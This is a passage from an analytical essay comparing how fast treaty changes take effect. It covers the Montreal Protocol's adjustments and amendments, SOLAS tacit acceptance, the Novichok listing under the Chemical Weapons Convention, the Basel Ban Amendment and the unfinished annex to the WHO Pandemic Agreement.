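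The study can't show whether framework conventions save time. It counts ratifications at a single date, so two treaties that opened together and had 100 members in 2006 look identical even if one gained them in three years and the other in twenty. It also leaves out the years of bargaining before adoption and doesn't link each convention to the protocol that followed.

### How long the second step took

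The sulphur protocol to the 1979 air pollution convention required its parties to cut emissions, or their flow across borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries, and the 2012 tobacco protocol requires controls on the supply chain to prevent smuggling.

| | Air pollution: sulphur protocol | Climate: Kyoto Protocol | Tobacco: illicit trade protocol |
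|---|---|---|---|
| Convention adopted | 13 November 1979 | 9 May 1992 | 21 May 2003 |
| Convention in force | 16 March 1983 | 21 March 1994 | 27 February 2005 |
| Protocol adopted | 8 July 1985 | 11 December 1997 | 12 November 2012 |
| Protocol in force | 2 September 1987 | 16 February 2005 | 25 September 2018 |
| Adoption of convention to adoption of protocol | 5 years 8 months | 5 years 7 months | 9 years 6 months |
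| Adoption of convention to protocol in force | 7 years 10 months | 12 years 9 months | 15 years 4 months |

All three protocols took much longer to agree than the ozone protocol, which came thirty months after its convention. The tobacco convention, however, was stronger than most framework conventions. It gave each party three years to put large health warnings on packets and five years to ban advertising, subject to constitutional limits. Binding measures on tobacco therefore came well before the protocol, which dealt with smuggling.

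Much of the delay came before negotiations on a protocol began. The Nordic countries proposed the 30% sulphur cut in June 1983, at the first meeting of the parties to the air pollution convention. The parties to the climate convention ordered talks on a protocol in April 1995, also at their first meeting, and the parties to the tobacco convention did so in July 2007, at their second. States adopted the protocols 25, 32 and 64 months after those meetings. Each meeting came about three to four years after states had adopted the convention, and at least 21 months of that time passed before the convention entered into force.

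The ozone negotiators avoided this wait by starting before their convention was in force. A framework convention can therefore slow the next step if governments wait for its first official meeting to begin. Procedure may not fully explain the wait, though, since governments that agreed on limits could have started sooner.

The time from a protocol's adoption to its entry into force depends partly on the ratification threshold negotiators set. The sulphur protocol needed 16 ratifications and took 26 months. The tobacco protocol needed 40 (Eccleston-Turner, Wenham and colleagues, 2024, *Response to proposals for 'protocols' of the Pandemic Agreement*) and took almost six years. Kyoto needed 55, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and took more than seven years. A low threshold brings a treaty into force sooner, but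 the treaty may then bind mainly states that were already willing. Ten governments had promised the sulphur protocol's 30% cut at a separate meeting in Ottawa in March 1984, more than a year before it was adopted. Britain and the United States, both large emitters, did not join the protocol.

### A ready text without a framework treaty

States responded much faster after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October. It requires a state to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and to give the time, place and nature of the release.

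No framework convention on the subject existed, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985. Government experts used them to draft the convention in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. The requirements for entry into force were also unusually light, since only three states had to join and a state could bind itself by signature alone.

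A ready text and an existing organisation can therefore help states agree a treaty very quickly, at least when they want one. The guidelines had done little before that. They were fifteen months old when the reactor exploded, but they were voluntary, so the Soviet Union had no duty under them to warn its neighbours. It announced the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later.

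Notification of nuclear accidents was also easier to agree on than pollution limits. Downs lists this among coordination problems, in which no state gains by breaking the common rule. Soviet secrecy suggests this is too simple, since a government may want to hide its own accident while hearing promptly about everyone else's. Still, giving notice is far less demanding than changing how reactors are built or run. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, although they had the same organisation and the same accident to prompt them. A draft prepared in advance probably saved some months in 1986, but the modest duty seems to have done more to speed agreement.

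### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. The hardest issue was access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. Countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Many governments regard this exchange as the core of the treaty.

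By 2024 some negotiators wanted to adopt the text already agreed and leave this issue to a later instrument. Eccleston-Turner, Wenham and seven other scholars advised against it. They feared that states would never settle the issue, or that some would join the main treaty and avoid the part they found most burdensome. They argued that a rule obliging members to join future protocols would not help, because no government would sign a "blank cheque". They also predicted that governments would delay ratifying the main treaty until they had seen the later instrument.

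As a compromise, states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, WHO records, but left the details of the exchange to an annex that forms part of the treaty. The agreement opens for signature only after they adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. This prevents governments from joining the main treaty without the annex, but it also means they cannot yet join even the parts on which everyone agrees. If the details had been left to a separate protocol, the agreement could have opened for signature in 2025, although many governments might have waited anyway.

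Negotiators meant to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. A session in March ended without agreement, and on 1 May WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators needed more time. The Assembly then extended the talks to May 2027, or to an earlier special session. In September, negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that positions were converging but that there was no consensus.

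The most recent session ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, said afterwards that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (quoted in News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The target is still May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if negotiators meet it, the agreement will need 60 ratifications. The tobacco convention, also negotiated at WHO, needed only 40 and took 21 months from adoption to enter into force. If the Pandemic Agreement also took 21 months from May 2027, it would bind its first parties in early 2029, more than seven years after states decided to negotiate it.

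## How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits without new ratification

The sulphur, Kyoto and tobacco protocols each took effect only after enough governments had ratified them, and changes to them would normally need ratification too. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on a substance it already covers without ratifying again. They adopt an adjustment, which typically binds every party about eight months later, including any that opposed it.

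### From assessment to binding limit

The procedure starts with Article 6 of the protocol, which requires the parties to review the protocol's limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990, with the help of expert panels. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) lists three panels: one on the science of the ozone layer, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

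Article 2(9) of the Protocol, printed in *The Ozone Treaties*, a collection of the current texts, allows the parties to adjust limits on the basis of the panels' assessments, but no finding obliges them to do so. Any proposal must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

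The United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, then notifies every party. The adjustment binds all of them six months after the notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. A party can avoid the new limit only by leaving the protocol, which the ozone convention's default rule allows only after four years as a party and with a year's notice.

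The double majority gives a fairly small group a veto. If 60 developing and 30 developed countries vote, 15 developed countries can defeat a proposal that the other 75 governments support. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured the largest users. The parties replaced that rule in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

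As of 2007, the parties had never needed to vote on an adjustment. They have adopted only one since then, at Quito in 2018, and its official notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), records no vote. The voting rule may still matter, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle for the best consensus it can get.

An adjustment can be a new phase-out schedule or a change to a single number. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), for example, are substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to ozone. A developed country's cap on HCFCs had been its 1989 use of HCFCs plus 3.1% of its 1989 use of CFCs, with each chemical weighted by the harm it does to ozone. In 1995 the parties cut the 3.1% to 2.8%, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). For a country that had used 10,000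 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989, this would lower the cap from 510 tonnes to 480, or about 6%.

An adjustment binds every party, but the deadlines can differ. Developing countries with low consumption could delay the CFC limits by ten years. The 1995 adjustments applied this delay to the schedule the parties had agreed in 1990 rather than the stricter one of 1992. These countries therefore had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, whereas developed countries had to stop by 1996.

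### Two changes adopted on the same day

At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment replaced the original plan to halve the use of the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it set the same end date for halons. The amendment added new chemicals, including other CFCs and the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and provided for financial help to developing countries.

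The adjustment entered into force on 7 March 1991, 251 days after it was adopted. The amendment took 773 days, entering into force on 10 August 1992, and bound only the parties that had ratified it.

The parties have since repeated this pairing at three other meetings. The table shows when each change entered into force and how many days that was after its adoption. For 1997 and 2007, the days are counted from the last day of the meeting.

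| Meeting | Adopted | Adjustment in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (251 days) | 10 August 1992 (773 days) |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 (301 days) | 14 June 1994 (566 days) |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (242 days) | – |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 (261 days) | 10 November 1999 (784 days) |
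| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (238 days) | 25 February 2002 (815 days) |
| Montreal | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 (236 days) | – |
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | – | 1 January 2019 (808 days) |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 (224 days) | – |

The slowest adjustment took 301 days to take effect, and the fastest amendment took 566. At the four meetings that produced both, the adjustment took effect between 265 and 577 days sooner than the amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's handbooks differ by a day on the Copenhagen adjustment, and the 2003 edition puts the 1997 adjustment a day earlier than the depositary's notice implies, but neither discrepancy affects the pattern.

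An adjustment takes more than six months to enter into force because the six-month period starts only when the depositary sends the notice. The treaty requires the depositary to do this "forthwith", but it took 42 days after the Quito meeting, 60 after Vienna and 79 after the 1997 meeting in Montreal. After Copenhagen it took nearly four months, judging by the date of entry into force. Sending the notices promptly could have saved weeks or months without any change to the treaty.

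Slow ratification accounts for only part of the amendments' delay. Negotiators usually set an earliest start date, and the amendment takes effect then if 20 parties have ratified it. Otherwise it takes effect 90 days after the twentieth ratification. The Copenhagen Amendment's earliest date was 1 January 1994, 402 days after its adoption, and it took effect 164 days after that. The 1997 amendment took effect 313 days after its earliest date, and the Beijing Amendment 420 days after. Negotiators presumably chose these dates to give governments time to ratify, so ratification probably explains some of the planned wait too.

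Some governments may also have delayed ratifying the amendments because of their content, such as the financial terms agreed in London, so procedure may not explain the whole difference. But a government that disliked an adjustment could not delay it by withholding ratification.

### Who was bound, and when

Amendments take effect more slowly than their dates of entry into force suggest, because only the first 20 or so parties are bound on that date. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the official record for Copenhagen, lists when each party joined. Canada was the twentieth party to ratify, in March 1994, two weeks after the United States. Japan followed in December 1994, the United Kingdom in January 1995 and France in January 1996. India and China joined in 2003 and Russia in December 2005, thirteen years after the meeting.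 The Copenhagen meeting also adjusted the original limits, and those adjustments had applied to all parties since September 1993.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows the difference between adjustments and amendments. It replaces the old limits with the adjusted ones, but for the amendments it has to print several versions together, with the London changes in bold, the Copenhagen changes in italics and the superseded 1987 wording in square brackets. By 31 July 1993, three years after the London meeting, 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment, and the old wording still applied to the rest.

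The Copenhagen Amendment now has 197 parties, nearly as many as the protocol itself, and trade rules probably helped. The London Amendment requires its parties to ban imports of each newly listed chemical from any state that has not accepted the limits on that chemical. A government that put off ratifying therefore risked losing export markets. Such pressure can bring in nearly every state, but in the Copenhagen case it took almost two decades.

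A related limit of the fast procedure is that an adjustment presumably can't bind a state that has never accepted controls on the chemical concerned.

### How far the schedules moved

The London adjustment called for a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the cuts, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). At Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end of CFC use forward by four years. The table shows a developed country's annual limit on use of the main CFCs, as a percentage of its 1986 level, excluding exemptions for essential uses.

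| Year | Limit agreed in London, 1990 | Limit agreed in Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 to 1999 | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 onwards | 0% | 0% |

Under the London schedule, a country could have used 2.45 times its 1986 consumption in total from 1994 onwards. Under the Copenhagen schedule, it could use half its 1986 consumption in total, or 80% less. The parties also moved the end of halon use from 2000 to 1994 and that of methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996.

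The London adjustment became law 522 days before the London Amendment, but for countries that ratified promptly, the time saved didn't change any deadline. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, and its first tighter limit on CFCs applied only from January 1995. If the parties had put the CFC schedule in the amendment instead, it would still have been in force more than two years before that limit applied. The amendment's own limits on newly controlled chemicals first applied in January 1993, nearly five months after it took effect. The adjustment did bind the countries that would have ratified late, and it gave companies earlier certainty that the limits would apply everywhere.

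The time saved mattered more at Copenhagen. The parties agreed to cut CFCs by 75% and end halons from 1 January 1994, just over thirteen months away. The adjustment entered into force about 100 days before that deadline, while the amendment adopted with it entered into force 164 days after, when Japan and most of the large European economies had still not ratified it. If the cuts had needed ratification, negotiators would probably have chosen a later year. Some governments might have met the 1994 limits anyway, since the protocol allows parties to take stricter measures than it requires, but they would have had no assurance that their competitors faced the same limits.

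The parties later used the procedure on chemicals that amendments had brought into the treaty. In 1995 they set 2010 as the date for developed countries to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) moved the date to 2005. In 2007 the parties' *Decision XIX/6* sped up the phase-out of HCFCs. Developing countries had been due to freeze their use from 2016 at its 2015 level, which gave them a reason to let it grow until then. The decision required them to freeze it in 2013 at its average level for 2009 and 2010.

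The procedure can also loosen limits. The Quito adjustment allowed some uses of HCFCs to continue after the general phase-out, including servicing old fire-fighting equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. It took effect about six months before developed countries' phase-out date of 1 January 2020. It was the fastest of the seven sets of adjustments, and an amendment would probably have missed the date.

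### From the Ozone Trends Panel to London

The response to new evidence is best measured from the March 1988 report of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists organised by NASA. The panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern latitudes and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole, neither of which the negotiators in Montreal had known.

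The London meeting came 27 months after the report, and its adjustment took effect 36 months after the report. If the tighter CFC schedule had needed ratification and had moved at the pace of the London Amendment, it would have taken effect after 53 months. The adjustment procedure therefore cut the time from evidence to binding law by about a third, but it did not shorten the 27 months before governments agreed. The first tighter CFC limit applied in January 1995, almost seven years after the report, and ratification at the London Amendment's pace would not have delayed it.

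The protocol's own timetable may even have delayed tighter limits. Governments could not adjust the protocol until it entered into force in January 1989, and a proposal then had to circulate for six months. With an assessment ready, they could therefore have adopted an adjustment in about July 1989 at the earliest. But Article 6 scheduled the first review for 1990, which negotiators had chosen before the panel reported. In the Helsinki Declaration of May 1989, governments had already called for an end to CFC use by 2000, which suggests that they were willing to act a year before the legal decision.

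The timetable does not account for that whole year, because experts also had to work out whether industry could manage without CFCs, and governments were negotiating over money for developing countries. The London Amendment stated that developing countries' ability to meet the limits would depend on financial help and access to technology. The CFC phase-out and the money were parts of one bargain, but only the phase-out could use the fast procedure. The parties therefore set up an interim fund, which began work in 1991, to provide money until the amendment was in force.

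### New chemicals still need ratification

Article 2(10) requires the parties to use the convention's amendment procedure when they add a chemical to the protocol. The 1987 text also referred to that procedure, but it included a sentence under which a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. A government could have read that sentence as allowing the parties to add chemicals without ratification. The parties deleted it in the London Amendment.

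The parties also usually add new kinds of control by amendment. The protocol already limited HCFC consumption when they met in Beijing in 1999, but they used an amendment to add limits on production and a ban on trade with non-parties.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the clearest example of the restriction. Companies adopted these gases to replace CFCs and HCFCs because they contain no chlorine and do little harm to ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Since the protocol did not cover HFCs, the parties could not limit them by adjustment. Governments first proposed an amendment in 2009 and did not adopt it until 15 October 2016, in Kigali.

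The amendment then took 808 days to enter into force because its text set a start date of 1 January 2019. According to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), the parties had met the condition of 20 ratifications by 17 November 2017, more than a year before that date, so slow ratification did not cause the delay. The first HFC limits for most developed countries also applied from 1 January 2019. An adjustment taking the average 250 days would have become law in June 2017, about eighteen months sooner, but those countries would still have faced no HFC limits before 2019 unless the parties had also agreed to earlier ones. Negotiation took seven years, most of the decade between the first proposal and the first limits.

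The amendment restricts HFC trade with states that stay outside it, but these rules start in 2033 at the earliest and need 70 ratifications. The restrictions come later and are harder to trigger than those on CFCs, so governments outside the amendment face weaker pressure to join than they did then.

Now that the protocol covers HFCs, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. They had not done so by June 2026, when the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* still listed the 2018 changes as the latest. The parties adopted adjustments at five meetings in the 1990s and at only two after that, partly because most of the original chemicals had reached zero in developed countries by 1996, which left less to tighten. But the HFC schedule runs for decades, and having a fast procedure has not been enough to get the parties to shorten it.

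### From the treaty to national law

An adjustment binds states, so it affects a chemical company only when the company's government has a law or regulation that puts the new limit into effect.

In the United States, Congress prepared for this in 1990. Section 606 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to issue a stricter phase-out schedule if current scientific information, including an assessment under the protocol, shows that a faster schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment, or if the availability of substitutes makes one practicable. According to the text published by FindLaw, the EPA must also do so if a change to the protocol makes the protocol's schedule faster than the American one. Anyone may petition the agency to act under the section, and it must grant or deny the petition within 180 days.

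The statute therefore gives the EPA standing authority to follow an adjustment without a new act of Congress, and in some circumstances to act before the parties do. The agency must still publish a proposed rule and take public comments, so the six-month period in Article 2(9) may end before American companies face a new limit. The Act's definition of the protocol, in the U.S. Code (2015), covers adjustments that the parties have adopted and amendments that have entered into force, so Congress accepted in advance that later adjustments would count as part of the treaty.

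Amendments must go through the Senate, which can make them much slower than adjustments. The parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment in Beijing in December 1999. President Clinton sent the amendment to the Senate on 22 June 2000, and the adjustment took effect five weeks later. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Beijing Amendment")* (2000) explains that the United States could not join the Beijing Amendment until it had joined the 1997 one. The Senate had not yet approved the 1997 amendment, nearly three years after its adoption.

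Congress can also limit the effect of later adjustments. After the parties moved the methyl bromide phase-out to 2005, Congress ordered the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the protocol's as of 21 October 1998. By naming a date, Congress avoided committing itself to any faster schedule the parties might adopt later.

A dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide led an American court to consider whether the parties' decisions, as well as their adjustments, can bind the EPA. Decisions are a third kind of act, alongside adjustments and amendments. The parties use them to grant exemptions for "critical uses" from the 2005 ban, as the 1997 adjustment allows. The process was slow, taking about two and a half years. The EPA invited applications in May 2002, and the United States asked the parties for about 10,000 tonnes in February 2003. The parties deadlocked that November, then approved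 8,942 tonnes at an extra meeting in March 2004. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports and the rest from existing stocks. The EPA issued its final rule in December 2004.

The NRDC sued the EPA for allowing the full amount of new production. It argued that the parties' decisions required the agency to first deduct the stocks that American companies already held. Its expert estimated that the new production would lead to more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

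Both sides had agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on the legal status of adjustments. The judges feared that treating the decisions as law would mean Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed a treaty to be changed without the Senate's consent. The same concern could apply to adjustments, because they also change American obligations without a new Senate vote.

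Adjustments still have a stronger legal basis than decisions because the Senate approved the treaty that contains Article 2(9), Congress named adjustments in the statute, and the EPA implements them through its own rules. A case note with the same title as the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), also classes the constitutional remarks as dicta, meaning comments that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts. Even so, the ruling gives American negotiators a reason to be wary of similar procedures in other treaties.

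### Why other treaties have not copied it

Gehring had found no imitators of the procedure by 2007, and the protocol's later history supports his explanation that states accepted it because they knew which chemicals it covered. In 1990 the parties removed a sentence that might have let them add chemicals by vote. They had just used the fast procedure successfully, but they still wanted ratification for anything new. Each state has accepted automatic tightening for a chemical only after agreeing to control that chemical.

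The terms around the procedure also made it easier to accept. Developing countries received extra time and money, and either developing or developed countries, as a group, could block a decision. Users with no good substitute could ask for an exemption. Governments would take a larger risk by joining a treaty that copied Article 2(9) without these protections.

That risk also depends on what the treaty regulates. A stricter limit on CFCs affected a few manufacturers and their industrial customers, whereas a stricter limit on carbon dioxide would affect energy, transport and farming. Few governments would let other states impose a carbon dioxide limit on them by majority vote. An opt-out procedure keeps much of the speed and still lets each government refuse a particular change.

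## Treaty changes that bind unless a state objects

Unlike a Montreal adjustment, a treaty change made by opt-out, or tacit acceptance, does not bind a government that objects in time. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties. Forty governments want a change enough to take it through their parliaments, ten oppose it and a hundred have no strong view. If two-thirds of the parties must ratify, the change needs 100 ratifications, gets 40 and binds nobody. Under an opt-out, the ten opponents object and the change binds the other 140. The result differs because an opt-out counts the silence of the hundred governments with no strong view as consent instead of refusal.

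Lawyers often describe a state's failure to object as implicit consent. Gehring suspects that this reading mainly protects the principle that no state is bound against its will. He argues that, in practice, the meeting of the parties now makes the decision rather than each government.

### What an objection does

In the simplest version, an objection exempts only the government that makes it from the change. Under other treaties, objections can stop the change for everyone. One objection is enough to stop a change to an annex under the 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea. It takes a third of the parties under the 1979 convention on European wildlife, and 16 states under the 1992 convention on industrial accidents.

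Under the 1946 whaling convention, when one government objects to a change, the others get more time to decide whether they still want to be bound. Gehring explains that such rules protect governments from having to accept a new duty while their competitors reject it.

If a state objects to a proposed change under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a meeting of all the parties decides the question. The decision binds the objecting state too.

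### Ship safety before and after 1974

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, oversees the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The convention sets rules on matters such as hull construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties accepted it. IMO explains that such rules usually meant amending a treaty took more acceptances than bringing it into force had, especially once many states had joined.

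Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention in six years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In November 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included those amendments and introduced tacit acceptance. Under tacit acceptance, a change to most of the technical rules takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or unless objections come from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The parties normally have two years to object, but IMO's safety committee can shorten this to one. The change takes effect six months after the objection period ends, so the minimum is eighteen months.

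The table shows the wait from adoption to legal effect. For the older amendments, the wait ends on 25 May 1980, when the new convention brought their content into force. The last three rows come from the UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020).

| Amendment adopted | Took effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 25 May 1980, through the new convention | over 13 years |
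| 1967 | same | over 12 years |
| 1968 | same | over 11 years |
| 1969 | same | over 10 years |
| 1971 | same | over 8 years |
| 1973 | same | over 6 years |
| 20 November 1981 | 1 September 1984 | 2 years 9 months |
| 21 April 1988 | 22 October 1989 | 1 year 6 months |
| 22 May 2014 | 1 January 2016 | 1 year 7 months |
| 19 May 2016 | 1 January 2020 | 3 years 7 months |
| 15 June 2017 | 1 January 2020 | 2 years 6 months |

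The median wait fell from more than ten years to two and a half. Even the slowest change under tacit acceptance took effect at least two and a half years faster than the quickest older one.

The older figures may exaggerate the problem a little, since governments had less reason to accept an amendment once they knew that a new convention would replace it. But the 1966 amendments had already been pending for about eight years when governments adopted that convention. Ship safety also suits the procedure. Most governments want common standards, and few lose much when lifeboat rules change, so they probably failed to ratify amendments more from inertia than from opposition.

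The April 1988 amendments followed the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Governments took thirteen months to agree on new rules for ferries, which took effect eighteen months later, the minimum the procedure allows. Later changes have often taken longer than the procedure requires because IMO now has most of them take effect on set dates four years apart, to spare shipbuilders and crews constant revisions. Governments choose to accept this delay, whereas under the older rule they could not control when a change took effect.

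The fast procedure also took time to set up, because the 1974 convention that contained it needed ratification and took five and a half years to enter into force.

### The Novichok listing

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. The Skripals survived. In late June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

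The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules. Governments must declare their work with the chemicals in Schedule 1, the most dangerous group, and admit inspectors. Schedule 1 did not include any Novichok, and the schedules had not changed since the convention entered into force in April 1997.

Article XV of the convention sets out how to change them. A party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that runs the treaty. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties. If a party objects, the full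 conference decides at its next session.

The dates in the table come from two OPCW documents: the conference decision, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). The exception is the date for the Russian objection, which comes from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022).

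| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the attack to a formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Executive Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Objection period, until Russia objected | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Wait for the conference to decide | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Notice sent to all parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
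| Fixed period before legal effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |
| Total | | 826 |

More than a quarter of the time passed before the procedure began. OPCW laboratories had confirmed the poison's identity by 12 April 2018. Guatemala had already asked whether the parties might need to change the schedules, and on 18 April Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change. According to Kelle, the delegates who made such calls did not fully appreciate that a member state had to file a formal request. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended considering a change in July, but the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did not propose one until October.

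The longest stage followed Russia's objection, which came five days before the deadline. Russia had filed a rival five-part proposal. The Council rejected it, largely because OPCW staff had found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to that rejection, so both proposals went to the conference, whose next session was in late November.

In *Updating the CWC*, Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) describe the bargaining in between. Russia offered to merge the proposals, the other three sponsors refused, and in September Russia dropped the disputed part. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus.

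Without the objection, and with the same thirteen days to send out the notice, the listing would have taken effect in late October 2019, about seven and a half months earlier than it did. The delay had some benefit, because the final list also covered another Novichok agent and two families of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had once studied.

An amendment to the convention itself would have been much harder. It fails if a single party votes against it, and every government that votes in favour must then ratify it. Russia could have blocked the listing by voting against the amendment, but under the faster procedure it could only delay the listing.

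The listing added less protection than its history might suggest, because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The Salisbury attack therefore broke the treaty whether or not the poison was listed. The June 2020 change affected the duty to declare and accept inspection. The OPCW advised that laboratories already working with the newly listed chemicals had to be declared by 2 October 2020. National law could add further delay. Canada had co-sponsored the proposal, but the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change entered into force for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date for all parties.

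Counting from Salisbury also makes the response look faster than it was. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew of the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the original negotiations for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. The procedure for adding the chemicals was available for more than twenty years before anyone used it, so most of that delay came from a decision to keep quiet about them.

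A list can also fall behind as soon as it is revised. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW tests found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any schedule.

### A ban that needed ratification

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste shows how long a treaty change can take to become binding without an opt-out procedure. In 1994 its parties decided by consensus to ban exports of hazardous waste from the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to other countries. Some governments argued that a decision alone could not bind them, so in September 1995 the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment.

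The Basel Convention's Ban Amendment entered into force on 5 December 2019, more than 24 years after its adoption. Eight days earlier, the OPCW conference had approved the Novichok listing, which took effect just over six months after approval.

Part of the delay came from the treaty's own wording. Until 2011 the parties disagreed about whether the required three-quarters should be calculated from the number of parties in 1995 or from the growing current total. Many governments also opposed the ban, or had little interest in it, because of the trade at stake. An opt-out rule would have brought in the indifferent states quickly, but the opponents would presumably have objected. Governments that wanted the ban could write it into their own law without waiting, as the European Union had done by the late 1990s.

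Changes to the Basel Convention's annexes bind every party that does not opt out, which allows a comparison within one treaty. In May 2019 the parties brought most mixed and dirty plastic waste under the rule that an exporter needs the importing country's consent. That change took effect on 1 January 2021, less than twenty months later. It was a milder measure than a ban, so the procedure explains only some of the difference in speed.

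### What the opt-out costs

The governments most likely to object are often those whose conduct the change is meant to alter. Members of the whaling convention can change the catch rules by a three-quarters vote, and the new rules bind every member that does not object in time, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's review *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996). In July 1982 they voted to pause all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, so the pause initially exempted several of the main whaling nations while binding dozens of countries that hunted few whales or none.

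Some states later withdrew their objections. Peru did so in 1983, and Japan did so after the United States, acting outside the treaty, threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters. Norway kept its objection and has relied on it to hunt whales commercially since 1993.

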